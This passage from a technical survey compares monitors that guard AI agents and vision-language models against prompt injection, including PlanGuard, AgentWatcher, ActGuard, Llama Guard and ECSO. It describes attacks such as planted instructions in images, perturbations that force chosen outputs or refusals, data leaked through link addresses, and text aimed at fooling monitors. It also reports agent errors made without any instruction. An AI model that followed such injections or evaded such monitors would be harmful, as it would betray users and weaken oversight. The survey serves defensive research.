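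An agent can also do the wrong thing without being instructed to. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator, a browser agent that works from screenshots, made 13 errors on 100 everyday tasks when OpenAI tested it without safeguards before release. Five of the errors were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient. A monitor that compares actions with requests might flag some of these errors too, just as an agreement check flags hallucinations.

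The monitor works in five steps:

1. It takes the user's request from a channel that the attacker can't write to.
2. It holds the proposed answer or action, including arguments such as an address or an amount.
3. In some designs, it also collects untrusted content that the model has read.
4. It judges whether the request accounts for the action: whether the user asked for it or the task needs it, and whether each argument comes from the user or from a source the user pointed to.
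5. It lets the action through, blocks it, asks the user, or removes the suspect content and has the model try again.

Another language model usually makes the judgement in step 4. The check relies on the request being specific enough to separate what the user wants from what an attacker wants. "What is the total?" is specific enough, but with "Deal with this letter", the right action depends almost entirely on the letter's contents.

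Designs differ most in step 3, where some monitors read the untrusted content and others don't. A monitor has to read that content to check an account number against the bill, but an injection that compromises the model it protects can then compromise the monitor too.

### A plan made from the request alone

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give a planner, itself a language model, only the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. The planner writes a reference set of actions, each with a tool name and arguments. Whenever the agent proposes an action, a fixed rule compares it with this set:

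- If the tool and its arguments both match, the action runs.
- If the tool isn't in the set, the rule blocks the action.
- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a second language model judges whether the difference is harmless, as it is between "last_week" and "lastweek".

A request for a receipt's total doesn't require a browser, so the agent's attempt to open the refund site would fail the check on tool names. The planted line can't influence the plan because the planner never receives the photograph.

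Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks on tool-using agents. They told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's results, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the effect of the defence. PlanGuard stopped every attack, whereas without it 56.90% of attacks meant to cause direct harm and 88.67% of those meant to steal data succeeded. Adding the second model cut the false-alarm rate from 27.00% to 0.97% on one part of the benchmark and from 38.01% to 3.28% on the other.

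Gong and Deng attribute the zero result to the planner's isolation, but the benchmark probably contributed. It has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers', so most attacks presumably needed a tool that no sensible plan would contain. An attack that keeps the expected tool and changes an argument goes to the second model, which reads the proposed arguments and the agent's stated reasoning. An injection may have shaped both. Gong and Deng reply that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into a field that accepts only a date or an amount, which is fair, but the body of an email accepts any text.

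They also concede a limit that matters a great deal for documents. If the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can list a payment but can't know the correct account. The rule can then approve a payment but has nothing to check the account number against.

### Rules for the content and the response

To check the account number, a monitor has to read the bill. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, let it read a small part of the untrusted content, which they select by attention. A separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the request, the content and the proposed action. Each content token $C^i$ then gets a score for how strongly the tokens of the action $a$ attend to it, averaged over the model's $L$ layers and the $H$ attention heads in each:

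$$\text{Attn}(C^i,a)=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|a|}\sum_{j=1}^{|a|}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{Attn}_l^h(C^i,a^j)$$

AgentWatcher finds three windows of ten tokens with high average scores and keeps 150 tokens before each and 50 after, to avoid cutting an instruction in half. A second model, Qwen-3-4B, reads these passages, the user's task, the action and a list of rules. It gives a short reason and a verdict, and quotes any injected text it finds.

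Ten rules describe what counts as an injection, such as text that requests work beyond the task or redirects the user to an outside source. For agents with tools, further rules describe what doesn't count. One exempts instructions that lead to an action the task needs. Another exempts content from a source the user named, so if the task is to read Alice's email, the monitor should treat Alice's instructions as harmless.

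The second exemption is too broad in the receipt example. The user photographed the receipt and asked about it, so it is a source the user named, and its planted line would count as harmless. But the line also redirects people to an outside site, which makes it an injection under another rule, and the rules don't specify which should prevail. The exemption doesn't distinguish permission to read a source from permission to follow every instruction in it.

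The rules nevertheless worked well in tests. On AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking tasks also used to test MELON, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of both attacks from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Results were similar for seven agent models. The tests on long documents are closer to forms (a) and (b) of the receipt attack, because the injected text told the model to add phishing links or advertisements, or to claim that a service was down. Those attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time without a defence and at most 6% of the time with AgentWatcher.

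The attention step contributed less than its place in the design suggests. On AgentDojo, attack success was the same when the researchers gave the monitor the full context instead of only the parts that step selected. Selection helped more on some long inputs, such as in code completion, where it cut the success rate of one attack from 10% to 3%.

AgentWatcher is partly an input filter. Its monitor is instructed to report any injection it finds, even when the agent's response is correct, so it should flag the receipt even though the model answers 23.40. This also causes false alarms. In one test on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and legitimate instructions from third parties, the agent was only verifying a one-time code it needed to buy the user a pencil set. The monitor still flagged as an injection a message in the mailbox from Alice, who wanted someone to buy her a light bulb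 and supplied her password.

Wang, Zou and colleagues call such cases inherently hard to classify without knowing whether to trust the sender. This is true of the message, but the action can be classified by whether it serves the user's task. Verifying the code helped buy the pencils, whoever Alice was. Buying the light bulb would have been unexpected instruction-following even if Alice was a friend with a broken lamp.

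A check takes 8.2 seconds on one high-end processor, so the researchers suggest running it only before risky actions such as payments.

### Tracing an action to its cause

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's action and looks for the text that prompted it. With each action, the agent also predicts one to three tools it may need next. The monitor compares the next action with these predictions, which change as the agent learns more and don't restrict what it can do.

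If the agent chooses a tool outside the prediction, ActGuard retrieves the five pieces of earlier tool output that are most similar to the action. It then hides each piece $s$ in turn and measures how much the chosen tool $f$ loses relative to the most likely predicted tool $g$:

$$\Delta(s)=\frac{1}{|f|}\log\frac{P(f\mid q,H)}{P(f\mid q,H\setminus s)}-\frac{1}{|g|}\log\frac{P(g\mid q,H)}{P(g\mid q,H\setminus s)}$$

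Here $q$ is the user's request, $H$ is the history, and $|f|$ and $|g|$ are the lengths of the tool names in tokens. In an invented example, the user asks an agent to copy the receipt's total into an expense sheet, and the agent tries to open the refund site. Hiding the planted line lowers the browser tool's probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises the spreadsheet tool's from 0.1 to 0.7. If each tool name is one token, the line's score is log 8 + log 7, or about 4.0. Hiding the shop's street address changes neither probability, so the address scores zero. ActGuard forwards any piece that scores above zero.

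If the agent chooses a predicted tool, ActGuard instead searches the earlier output for the source of the tool's arguments, such as a web address or an account number. Of the steps the researchers removed, this one mattered most. Without it, the attack success rate on AgentDyn's everyday tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. A monitor that checks only the tool's name evidently misses many attacks.

A verifier (GPT-5-mini by default) then reads the user's request, the action, the history, and the suspect pieces of text along with the neighbouring pieces. If it confirms an injection, ActGuard masks that text and the agent chooses its action again.

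| Agent model, on AgentDyn | Attack success, undefended | With ActGuard | Clean tasks completed, undefended | With ActGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.07% | 2.14% | 46.67% | 48.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.11% | 2.32% | 5.00% | 26.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.36% | 0.00% | 70.00% | 60.00% |

In the Gemini row, the undefended run is probably a poor baseline, because a defence shouldn't make an agent five times as successful when nobody is attacking it, and a simple text filter also reached 26.67%. The DeepSeek row may be the most useful for current models. The undefended agent already resisted most attacks. With the defence on, it resisted the rest too but completed six fewer of the 60 clean tasks.

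The choice of verifier affects usefulness more than security. GPT-5-mini found 97.43% of the injected pieces, and 87.50% of the pieces it marked were injections. GPT-4o-mini found slightly more, 98.47%, but only 68.99% of the pieces it marked were injections. Under attack, the agent completed 47.50% of users' tasks with GPT-5-mini as the verifier but only 23.96% with GPT-4o-mini, presumably because the masking removed text that the agent needed.

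ActGuard's predictions also come from the agent itself, which reads a history that can contain the attacker's text. An injection could therefore make the agent predict the attacker's tool, and the tool's name would match. The predictions held up fairly well under attack, with coverage on GPT-4o-mini falling only from 65.89% to 61.07%. A plan for the whole task, made at the start, fitted in 10.17% of cases without an attack and in none with one. This is an imperfect test of PlanGuard, which ignores the order of actions, and a whole plan is harder to get right than a single next step. Still, the result casts doubt on planning from the request alone when the agent has to discover what the task involves.

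### What the tests allow one to compare

Each design did well in its own test:

| Design | What the judgement draws on | Test | Attack success, before and after | Effect on clean tasks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | Request, action, agent's reasoning | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.90% and 88.67%, to 0% | False-alarm rates of 0.97% and 3.28% | Two model calls, not timed |
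| AgentWatcher | Request, action, selected content | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 22%, to 1% or less | Completion from 73% to 71% | 8.2 seconds per check |
| ActGuard | Request, action, history, suspect pieces | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.07%, to 2.14% | Completion from 46.67% to 48.33% | 52 seconds per task |

(The timing for ActGuard comes from a table labelled as DeepSeek's, although the success rates beside it match GPT-4o-mini's.)

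These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the benchmarks and agents differ. AgentWatcher and ActGuard were both tested on AgentDyn, but AgentWatcher protected GPT-4o, while ActGuard protected GPT-4o-mini. In that test, AgentWatcher let no attack through and the agent completed 48.3% of clean tasks. An attack success rate also isn't a detection rate, and ActGuard's 97.43% is a detection rate only for pieces of text, not for hijacked actions.

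Both designs that read the attacker's text seem to resist messages aimed at the monitor, at least simple ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues added a line telling any safety auditor to declare the text harmless, and the attack success rate didn't rise. AgentWatcher did slightly worse against a false definition of prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 9%, compared with 22% without a defense.

### When the evidence is a screenshot

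The researchers tested all three designs on text alone. PlanGuard looks easiest to adapt to images, since its planner needs only the request. But an agent that operates a screen has few tools, mainly clicking, typing and scrolling. Almost every plan would contain a click, so the monitor couldn't use the tool's name to spot an injected action. The planner also can't predict where a button will be on a page it hasn't seen, so the second model would have to judge nearly every click, largely from the agent's own account of what it was clicking.

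AgentWatcher's windows are better suited to text than to images. Each window covers 210 tokens, and Gemma-3-27B represents an entire image in 256 tokens, so one window would cover most of a screenshot. Smaller windows might not isolate the injected instruction either, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches.

ActGuard could use an OCR program to extract pieces of text and their positions. If the model proposed visiting the refund site, the system could match that address to the one on the receipt and paint over the planted line before the encoder processed the picture again. Painting over pixels should work better than blocking tokens because it removes the line before any mixing occurs. However, OCR would find no text in a rebus, and plain OCR output may not show whether a sentence came from the page's owner, an advertiser or a commenter.

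PlanGuard and ActGuard check only tool calls, as MELON did by default. They might stop an agent from opening the refund site but would not check an answer that advertises it. AgentWatcher can judge a written answer. If the user asks for the total, "The total is 23.40" answers the request and the address after it does not, so forms (a) and (b) are easy cases in principle. Form (c) is not, because 32.40 is just as relevant to the question.

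### OpenAI's monitor for Operator

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, had a separate monitor for prompt injection. In a May addendum on a version of Operator built on o3, OpenAI (2025) describes the monitor as the primary layer of defence. It reads the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects anything suspicious. By that description, the monitor is an input filter in the sense used here, because it checks the screen and not the answer or the action.

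OpenAI tested the model without the monitor on 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. The model followed the injection 62% of the time with no safeguards, 47% with written warnings alone, and 23% after the training used for release. The o3 version followed it 20% of the time in May. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures in January, they judged only one to be truly concerning. The monitor caught it, but a single case is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate.

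OpenAI relied on the user to check Operator's actions. It trained the model to request confirmation before steps with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In OpenAI's tests on 607 tasks, the model did so in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. The o3 version did so in 94%, including every financial transaction. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also paused whenever the user stopped watching.

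A confirmation request leaves the decision to the user, the only person who can authorize the action. However, the request comes from the model under attack, and OpenAI introduced the 607 tasks as a test of ordinary mistakes, so the confirmation rate could be lower when an injection instructs the model to proceed without asking. A separate program that held every payment until the user approved it wouldn't depend on the model to request confirmation.

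OpenAI has since published results from its own tests of newer models. In an update of August 3, 2026, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The tests measured the models' own resistance to injection rather than a monitor's performance. They also covered emails, files and tool results, so the rates can't be compared with Operator's 20%. About one attempt in 27 still succeeded on Sol, so a monitor is still useful.

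### Instructions that the user wants followed

Images often contain instructions that no attacker planted, and a driving agent that ignored them all would be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on images that carried either helpful or misleading text. The same words can help or mislead. "TURN RIGHT" may guide a car around a roadblock, refer to a car park that the driver doesn't want, or send the car off a cliff.

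In an image-editing test with GPT-4o, the agent followed 7.78% of the misleading instructions and 55.87% of the helpful ones. A filter that removed every embedded instruction or warning cut both figures to zero. Chang and colleagues did better by using three model calls instead of one. The first transcribes any text or symbols in the picture, the second compares them with the user's request and labels them helpful or misleading, and the third acts on that label. The agent then followed 1.11% of the misleading instructions and 99.00% of the helpful ones. However, the method depends on having text or symbols to transcribe, and misleading attacks that used perturbations computed on the target model's own weights still succeeded up to 56.22% of the time.

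Chang and colleagues sort instructions by how they affect safety and the user's intent, which isn't quite the same as sorting them by what the user authorised. One message they class as helpful is a notice on a picture that forbids changes, and they count the agent as correct if it obeys the notice and drops the edit the user asked for. Wang, Zou and colleagues, by contrast, include among their attacks text that makes a model refuse the user because of an invented restriction. It's impossible to tell from a printed notice whether the restriction is real or invented. If the user owns the picture, the agent should probably mention the notice and ask whether to go ahead with the edit.

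An agent can handle road signs more easily if it treats them as evidence rather than orders. A user who says "drive forward" has authorised driving on an open road, and a "Road Closed" sign is evidence that the road isn't open. The agent should stop because the user would want it to, whether or not the sign has any authority over the user. The same reasoning applies to a test in which Chang and colleagues told a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, with a handwritten note nearby that the paint was still wet. But a billboard that reads "TURN RIGHT" is not evidence about the road, so an agent told to drive ahead has no reason to turn.

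Checking whether an action serves the user's task won't detect false evidence. In another of their cases, someone had placed the words "Safe to land" on a rooftop where people were standing, and a drone agent built on Qwen chose that roof. The words weren't an instruction, and the user had asked the drone to land on a roof. To catch the error, a monitor would have to compare the claim with the people in the picture, which is an agreement check.

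For orders, the user's request decides. Each pair of rows below keeps the image and the action fixed and changes only the request:

| Image | User's request | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt with the planted line | "What is the total?" | Opens the refund site | Unexpected |
| Receipt with the planted line | "Get my refund the way this receipt says" | Opens the refund site | Authorised |
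| Form that says "Press Submit when finished" | "What does this form ask for?" | Presses Submit | Unexpected |
| Form that says "Press Submit when finished" | "Fill this in and send it" | Presses Submit | Required |

A detector that judges only the screenshot must give both rows of a pair the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. An action the user authorised can also be unwise. The user asked to go to the refund site in the second row, but the site may still be a fraud.

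The hardest request to handle is "Follow the steps in this picture", because the user authorizes the steps without listing them and may not have read them all. PlanGuard's planner would have no steps to work from, so it would probably leave out tools that the task needs, and those tools would be blocked. AgentWatcher's exemption for named sources would allow everything in the picture, including a step that someone added. ActGuard's verifier would have to check whether each step belonged to the task. If the picture shows how to set up a printer, "Press the Wi-Fi button" belongs, but "Email your contact list to this address" doesn't, because setting up a printer doesn't require it. MELON's nine false alarms all came from requests like this.

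Operator's reported system prompt, which Willison (2025) reproduced in January, tells the agent to ignore instructions on screen, but also to confirm with the user before following any from emails or websites. If the agent asked before every step of the printer guide, the user would soon start approving without reading. The agent could instead ask the user to approve the whole list of steps before it starts, and ask again only if a later action isn't on the list.

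## Is the output unsafe or unusual in form?

The checks described so far compare the output with the image, altered copies of it, the user's question or the user's task. An output classifier is a model or rule that labels an output, and it can work without knowing what the image shows. Some output classifiers detect unsafe content, such as instructions for a crime. Others detect unusual form, such as a random string or a web address that nobody asked for. These classifiers can detect a hijacked answer only if it is harmful or looks odd, and many injections produce answers that are neither.

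### Training a classifier to recognise harm

Many current classifiers of unsafe content resemble one from Meta. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to label messages as safe or unsafe according to a written list of risks. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, extended the idea to conversations about images. They built their classifier as follows:

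1. They adopted a harm taxonomy, a list that defines what counts as unsafe. It has 13 categories, including violent crime, non-violent crime such as fraud, privacy violations, and specialised medical or financial advice.
2. They collected examples. People wrote questions about images, and Meta's own models produced acceptable answers and, with the help of jailbreaks, harmful ones. People or a much larger model then labelled them, which gave 40,034 labelled answers.
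3. They trained an 11-billion-parameter VLM to output "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. They randomly left out categories that an example didn't violate, so that the classifier would learn to apply only the categories it was given.

To turn such a classifier into a monitor with an adjustable threshold, an operator can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score. For an image $X$, a question $q$ and an answer $A$:

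$$s = P(\text{unsafe}\mid \text{taxonomy},X,q,A), \qquad \text{flag if } s\ge\tau$$

If the score is 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 passes the answer and a threshold of 0.2 flags it.

A simpler classifier scores the answer alone, without $X$ or $q$. The image then can't mislead it directly, but it may lack the context that makes an answer dangerous. Suppose a user photographs two bottles and asks whether to mix their contents to clean the bath. "Yes, that works well" is fine if the bottles hold vinegar and water, but could be deadly if they hold bleach and ammonia. Only a classifier that also receives the image and the question can distinguish these cases.

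Such a classifier also receives the attacker's image, which could be altered to fool it. Chi and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations meant to make their classifier label 100 harmful conversations as safe. When it classified the user's prompt, changes of at most 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale raised the share of missed cases from 21% to 70%. When it classified the answer, changes of the same size raised the share only from 6% to 22%, and unlimited changes to the pixels raised it to 27%. The classifier evidently relied mostly on the answer's text in the second case, which made it harder to fool with perturbations but also suggests that it might make little use of the picture of the two bottles.

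### How well current classifiers detect harm

On Meta's internal test, Llama Guard 3 Vision detected 91.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 1.6% of safe ones. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 96.1%. GPT-4o, given the same taxonomy, detected 78.8% of unsafe answers and flagged 24.3% of safe ones, although whenever GPT-4o refused to give a classification, Meta counted that as an "unsafe" verdict.

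These figures don't hold up well on a later test. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes the 2025 successor, which accepts several images at once and adds a category for the abuse of tools that run code. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, an undated page, calls it the company's latest safeguard model. Meta's results for it on unsafe answers, as NVIDIA and Hugging Face reproduce them, are much lower:

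| Conversations with | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Change in detection from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 points |

Llama Guard 4 improves on its predecessor by 10 points for single images, so Llama Guard 3 Vision must have detected about 31% of unsafe answers on this test. The same classifier had scored 91.6% a few months earlier. Both tests were Meta's own, and the difference presumably comes from the choice of examples, since a classifier tends to do best on examples like those it learned from. Meta gives no precision for Llama Guard 4, but the F1 score for single images implies something near 35%. (The published figures are averages over categories, so the conversion is rough.)

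An outside test gave even less favourable results. On one set of conversations in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 4 flagged 61.3% of the unsafe conversations and 56.5% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. The sample is small, as the published rates are consistent with only 62 conversations of each kind, but the result shows how badly a classifier can do when it is tested on a different policy from the one it learned.

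Some newer classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner-VL, for instance, was trained on 123,000 examples with 631,000 reasoning steps, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which extends the approach to audio and video. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models as safety classifiers. They tested the models on user queries but not on answers, so the results below indicate how well the models recognise harm in images and text, not how well they monitor outputs.

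| Classifier | Detected: unsafe image, harmless text | Detected: harm only in the combination | Flagged: ordinary harmless questions | Flagged: harmless images with jailbreak-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80% | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 100% | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 71% | 8% | 3% | 3% |

MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, general models that received only instructions, did about as well as the specialised classifiers overall, or better. The last column covers innocent pictures paired with phrases common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the image. A classifier that flags three quarters of these must be reacting largely to the wording. Some classifiers also flagged inputs with no content. When Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced harmful image queries with blank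 placeholders, their fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Omni-30B still flagged 49% of them.

### ECSO

A VLM can also judge its own answer. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, found that small VLMs often gave harmful answers to questions that came with a picture, but nearly always refused without it. The image somehow weakened the language model's training to refuse harmful requests. Even so, when LLaVA and one other model were given 1,000 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, half of them unsafe, they classified more than 95% correctly.

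Their method, ECSO, uses both findings:

1. The VLM answers the question as usual.
2. The same VLM receives its answer, along with the question and image, and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the answer goes to the user.
3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM describes the image in words, with the user's question in view so that the description covers what the question needs.
4. The VLM answers again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

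Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on pictures that combined a harmful phrase with a matching scene. The share of LLaVA's answers that were harmless rose from 48.8% to 86.4%, averaged over eight kinds of harm. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its rows for the eight kinds average 48.8%, which also fits the improvement it reports.) On ordinary benchmarks, five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.59% of their own answers as harmful. These false alarms do little harm because the user still gets an answer instead of a refusal.

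Step 3 of ECSO could make an attack stronger if the injection is legible. A full description of the receipt might include the planted line, which would then reach the language model as text in its prompt, without the image. Models tend to follow injected commands more often as text than as pictures. However, ECSO would seldom reach step 3 with the receipt, because an advertisement for refunds would probably pass step 2.

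### Injections that contain nothing harmful

Harm classifiers respond to only some of the things an attacker may want. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, describe a perturbation attack, VMA, that forces a model to produce almost any chosen output, word for word. They used it for several goals, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues, whose *Localize and Neutralize* proposes a defence against perturbations, tested ECSO against five of them. The last three columns show the attack success rate without a defence and then with ECSO:

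| Goal | What the answer contains | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3-Vision | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | An exact sentence chosen by the attacker | 98% → 93% | 99% → 97% | 100% → 96% |
| Privacy leakage | Personal details | 98% → 90% | 100% → 11% | 100% → 15% |
| Watermarking | Random tokens | 78% → 5% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 22% |
| Hijacking | The result of a different task | 97% → 88% | 99% → 95% | 100% → 65% |
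| Denial of service | A refusal | 81% → 65% | 99% → 81% | 100% → 85% |

In the same study, ECSO served its intended purpose, cutting the success rate of jailbreak images, which aim at harmful content, from 68–97% to 6–14%. But a sentence such as a conference's name contains no harm for the model to detect, so manipulation almost always succeeds despite the defence. The results for privacy and random tokens vary greatly by model because each model judges its own output. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO depends on the model's own safety training, and Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) make the same criticism in *DefenSee*. They also describe an alternative, MLLM-Protector, in which a separate small model checks the output for harm. This removes the dependence on self-judgement but would still not flag the conference's name.

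The same limit applies to the most common commercial motives. An advertisement, a wrong total or an unrequested email to a colleague can achieve everything the attacker wanted without containing anything from the taxonomy. The refund site may well be a scam, which Meta's list covers, but the sentence "You can claim a refund at this address" would be the same if the site were honest, so the classifier would need information about the site. Clusmann and colleagues studied cases in which models denied tumours. "The liver looks healthy" may fall under specialised medical advice, but so may a correct report of a lesion, and a classifier that flags both can't tell them apart.

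An operator could add "unrequested advertising" to the taxonomy, since the classifier receives its categories as text. But the classifier would then have to judge from the request whether the user wanted the recommendation. This amounts to checking the output against the user's task, which a classifier trained to detect violence and fraud may do badly.

### Random strings and perplexity

Rules about form can detect some of these harmless-looking results, because many attack goals leave a recognisable trace. Random text is the clearest such trace. Wang, Wang and colleagues altered 874 images of Van Gogh paintings so that models asked to describe them would produce meaningless tokens. This worked on 87% to 98% of the images, depending on the model, with changes of at most 8 steps. They propose the method as a protection for artists, so the person who altered the picture may be its rightful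 owner.

The usual statistic for text like this is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$:

$$\text{PPL}(A)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t})\Big)$$

If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Four random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, have a perplexity of 10,000. A monitor might flag any answer with a perplexity above, say, 500.

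The probabilities must come from a separate language model that doesn't receive the image. A perturbation gives the target text a high probability in the attacked model, and therefore a low perplexity, even if the text is a random string.

The monitor can also miss a short string in a long answer. If 96 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 3 and the attacker appends four with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole answer is only about 4. The monitor should therefore compute perplexity over short windows and use the highest value. But short windows also make it more likely to flag legitimate strings. If the user asks for the authorisation code on a receipt, the correct answer might be "7QX4ZK19PLM2", which no language model could have predicted. Serial numbers, Wi-Fi passwords and unusual surnames cause the same false alarm.

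Perplexity doesn't detect fluent injections. In their manipulation test, Wang, Wang and colleagues forced exact outputs, such as a warning to the model and the full name of a conference, with an average success rate of about 90%. These outputs are fluent, and so is an advertisement for refunds. Chi and colleagues recommend perplexity filters for a different purpose, detecting the optimised strings that some attackers add to text prompts, and they expect more sophisticated attacks to get past the filters. There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for perplexity as a monitor of VLM outputs under visual injection.

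A perplexity check may still be useful alongside a harm classifier. When Chi and colleagues added an optimised string to harmful text answers, the share their classifier missed rose from 16% to 75%. They thought this attack would be difficult in practice, because the attacker would have to make the protected model output the string. With VMA, an attacker who has the weights of a small open model can do roughly that. Optimised strings tend to look like gibberish, so a perplexity check could catch an answer that the string got past the harm classifier.

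An answer can also be too predictable. Wang, Wang and colleagues used VMA to delay the token that ends an answer until the model had produced at least 10,000 tokens, which made it run 200 to 400 times as long. If such an answer repeats itself, its perplexity may be very low, so instead of checking for high perplexity, the monitor should limit the answer's length or flag text in which most five-word sequences occur more than once. A legitimate transcription of a long price list could break either rule.

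### Refusals and answers to the wrong task

An attacker can make a service useless by causing it to refuse requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues took 161 pairs of images and questions that models could nearly always answer, and added noise of at most 4 steps. The models then refused between 88% and 97% of the time. A harm classifier does not help detect this attack, because refusals are harmless.

A monitor can flag a refusal when neither the question nor the image raises a safety concern. It needs a phrase list or a small classifier to recognise refusals, and an input classifier to check the question and image. It can also check how often the model has refused the same kind of question before. If a model has refused 1 in 1,000 questions about totals, a refusal to give the total on the receipt is surprising.

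Models that aren't following injected instructions also refuse some harmless-looking questions. "Do you know the person in the image?" is one example, because many services decline to identify people, and Llama Guard 3 Vision treats an attempt to do so as a privacy violation. "I can't read the total" is also the right answer when a thumb covers the total in the image. A monitor that sorts refusals by the reason given would avoid some of these false alarms, but an attacker can also choose the reason the model gives.

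Hijacking, in which the model performs a different task from the one requested, is harder to detect from the output. For instance, the model might describe a picture when the user asked it to classify what it shows. Flagging any answer that isn't of the expected type, such as a number, a category or a paragraph, works when the two tasks require different kinds of output. When they don't, this check often flags normal answers. Before any attack, an AI judge counted 81% of Phi-3's answers to classification questions as captions, because a model asked what is in a picture often replies with a sentence about it.

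### Personal details, web addresses and tool calls

In another of their tests, Wang, Wang and colleagues used VMA to extract personal information about people in 438 images. With a limit of 8 steps, it succeeded at least 98% of the time on each of the four models. Such answers often contain email addresses, telephone numbers or card numbers, which a simple program can find. Card numbers include a check digit, which the program can use to rule out most other long numbers. But a correct transcription of a business card also contains an email address and a telephone number, so a rule that ignores the user's question would flag it.

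A web address is a useful sign of an injected instruction because many attacks need one. A monitor can extract every address from an answer, reduce it to its domain, and flag it unless the user typed that domain, asked for a link, or is using a service that has approved the site. An address that appears only in the image should still count as unexpected. The extraction also has to catch disguised addresses, such as "refund-site dot com" or those with look-alike letters from other alphabets. The rule wrongly flags an address when the user wants something from the page that happens to be a link. If someone asks where to complain about the meal, the correct answer is the feedback address on the receipt, and if they ask for a copy of the whole receipt, the answer will include every address on it.

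Checking only the format of tool calls won't find much, since every call that counted as a success in Chen and colleagues' tests was well formed. The frequency of a call is more informative. Suppose that in 20,000 earlier questions about receipt totals, the model opened a browser four times, or 0.02% of the time. A monitor could hold any call that occurs in fewer than 0.1% of similar requests. This shows only that the action is rare, not whether the user authorised it. An agent with no injected instructions would trigger the rule if it opened a page of exchange rates because the receipt was in Danish kroner, and a new service has no earlier requests to compare against.

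A link can also leak the user's data. Its address may contain extra text after the domain, which the site's owner receives when a browser requests the page. In some chat applications, this can happen without a click, because the application requests any picture embedded in the answer as soon as it displays the answer. An injection could therefore tell the model to embed a picture from the attacker's site and add the user's previous message to the picture's address. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested a related goal, leaking the conversation's context, with images meant to work under many prompts. Without a defence, perturbations limited to 16 steps succeeded 67% of the time, and those with 32 steps always did.

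To detect this, a monitor can undo common encodings in the text after the domain, then look for any run of, say, 12 characters that also occurs in the conversation or the system prompt. It should treat a long block that it can't decode as suspicious. But many helpful links also contain the user's words. If the user asks for directions to the café on the receipt, a map link will include the café's name and street, and a search link will include the search terms. An operator can avoid part of the problem by not loading pictures from unapproved sites, which stops the automatic request even if the monitor doesn't detect the data.

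### Comparing outputs across users

Some injections look ordinary in one conversation and strange in a thousand. An attacker who wants an image to work on strangers has to allow for questions they can't predict. Zhang, Ma and colleagues write the attacker's objective for such a universal image as a sum over many pairs of prompts $x^k$ and target answers $t^k$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t^k\mid x^k,\,y+\delta)$$

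Here $y$ is the original picture and $\delta$ is the perturbation. If every target is the same sentence, a monitor with only one user would have to ask extra questions to detect the repetition, as question-independence scores do. In a service with many users, the users already supply those questions.

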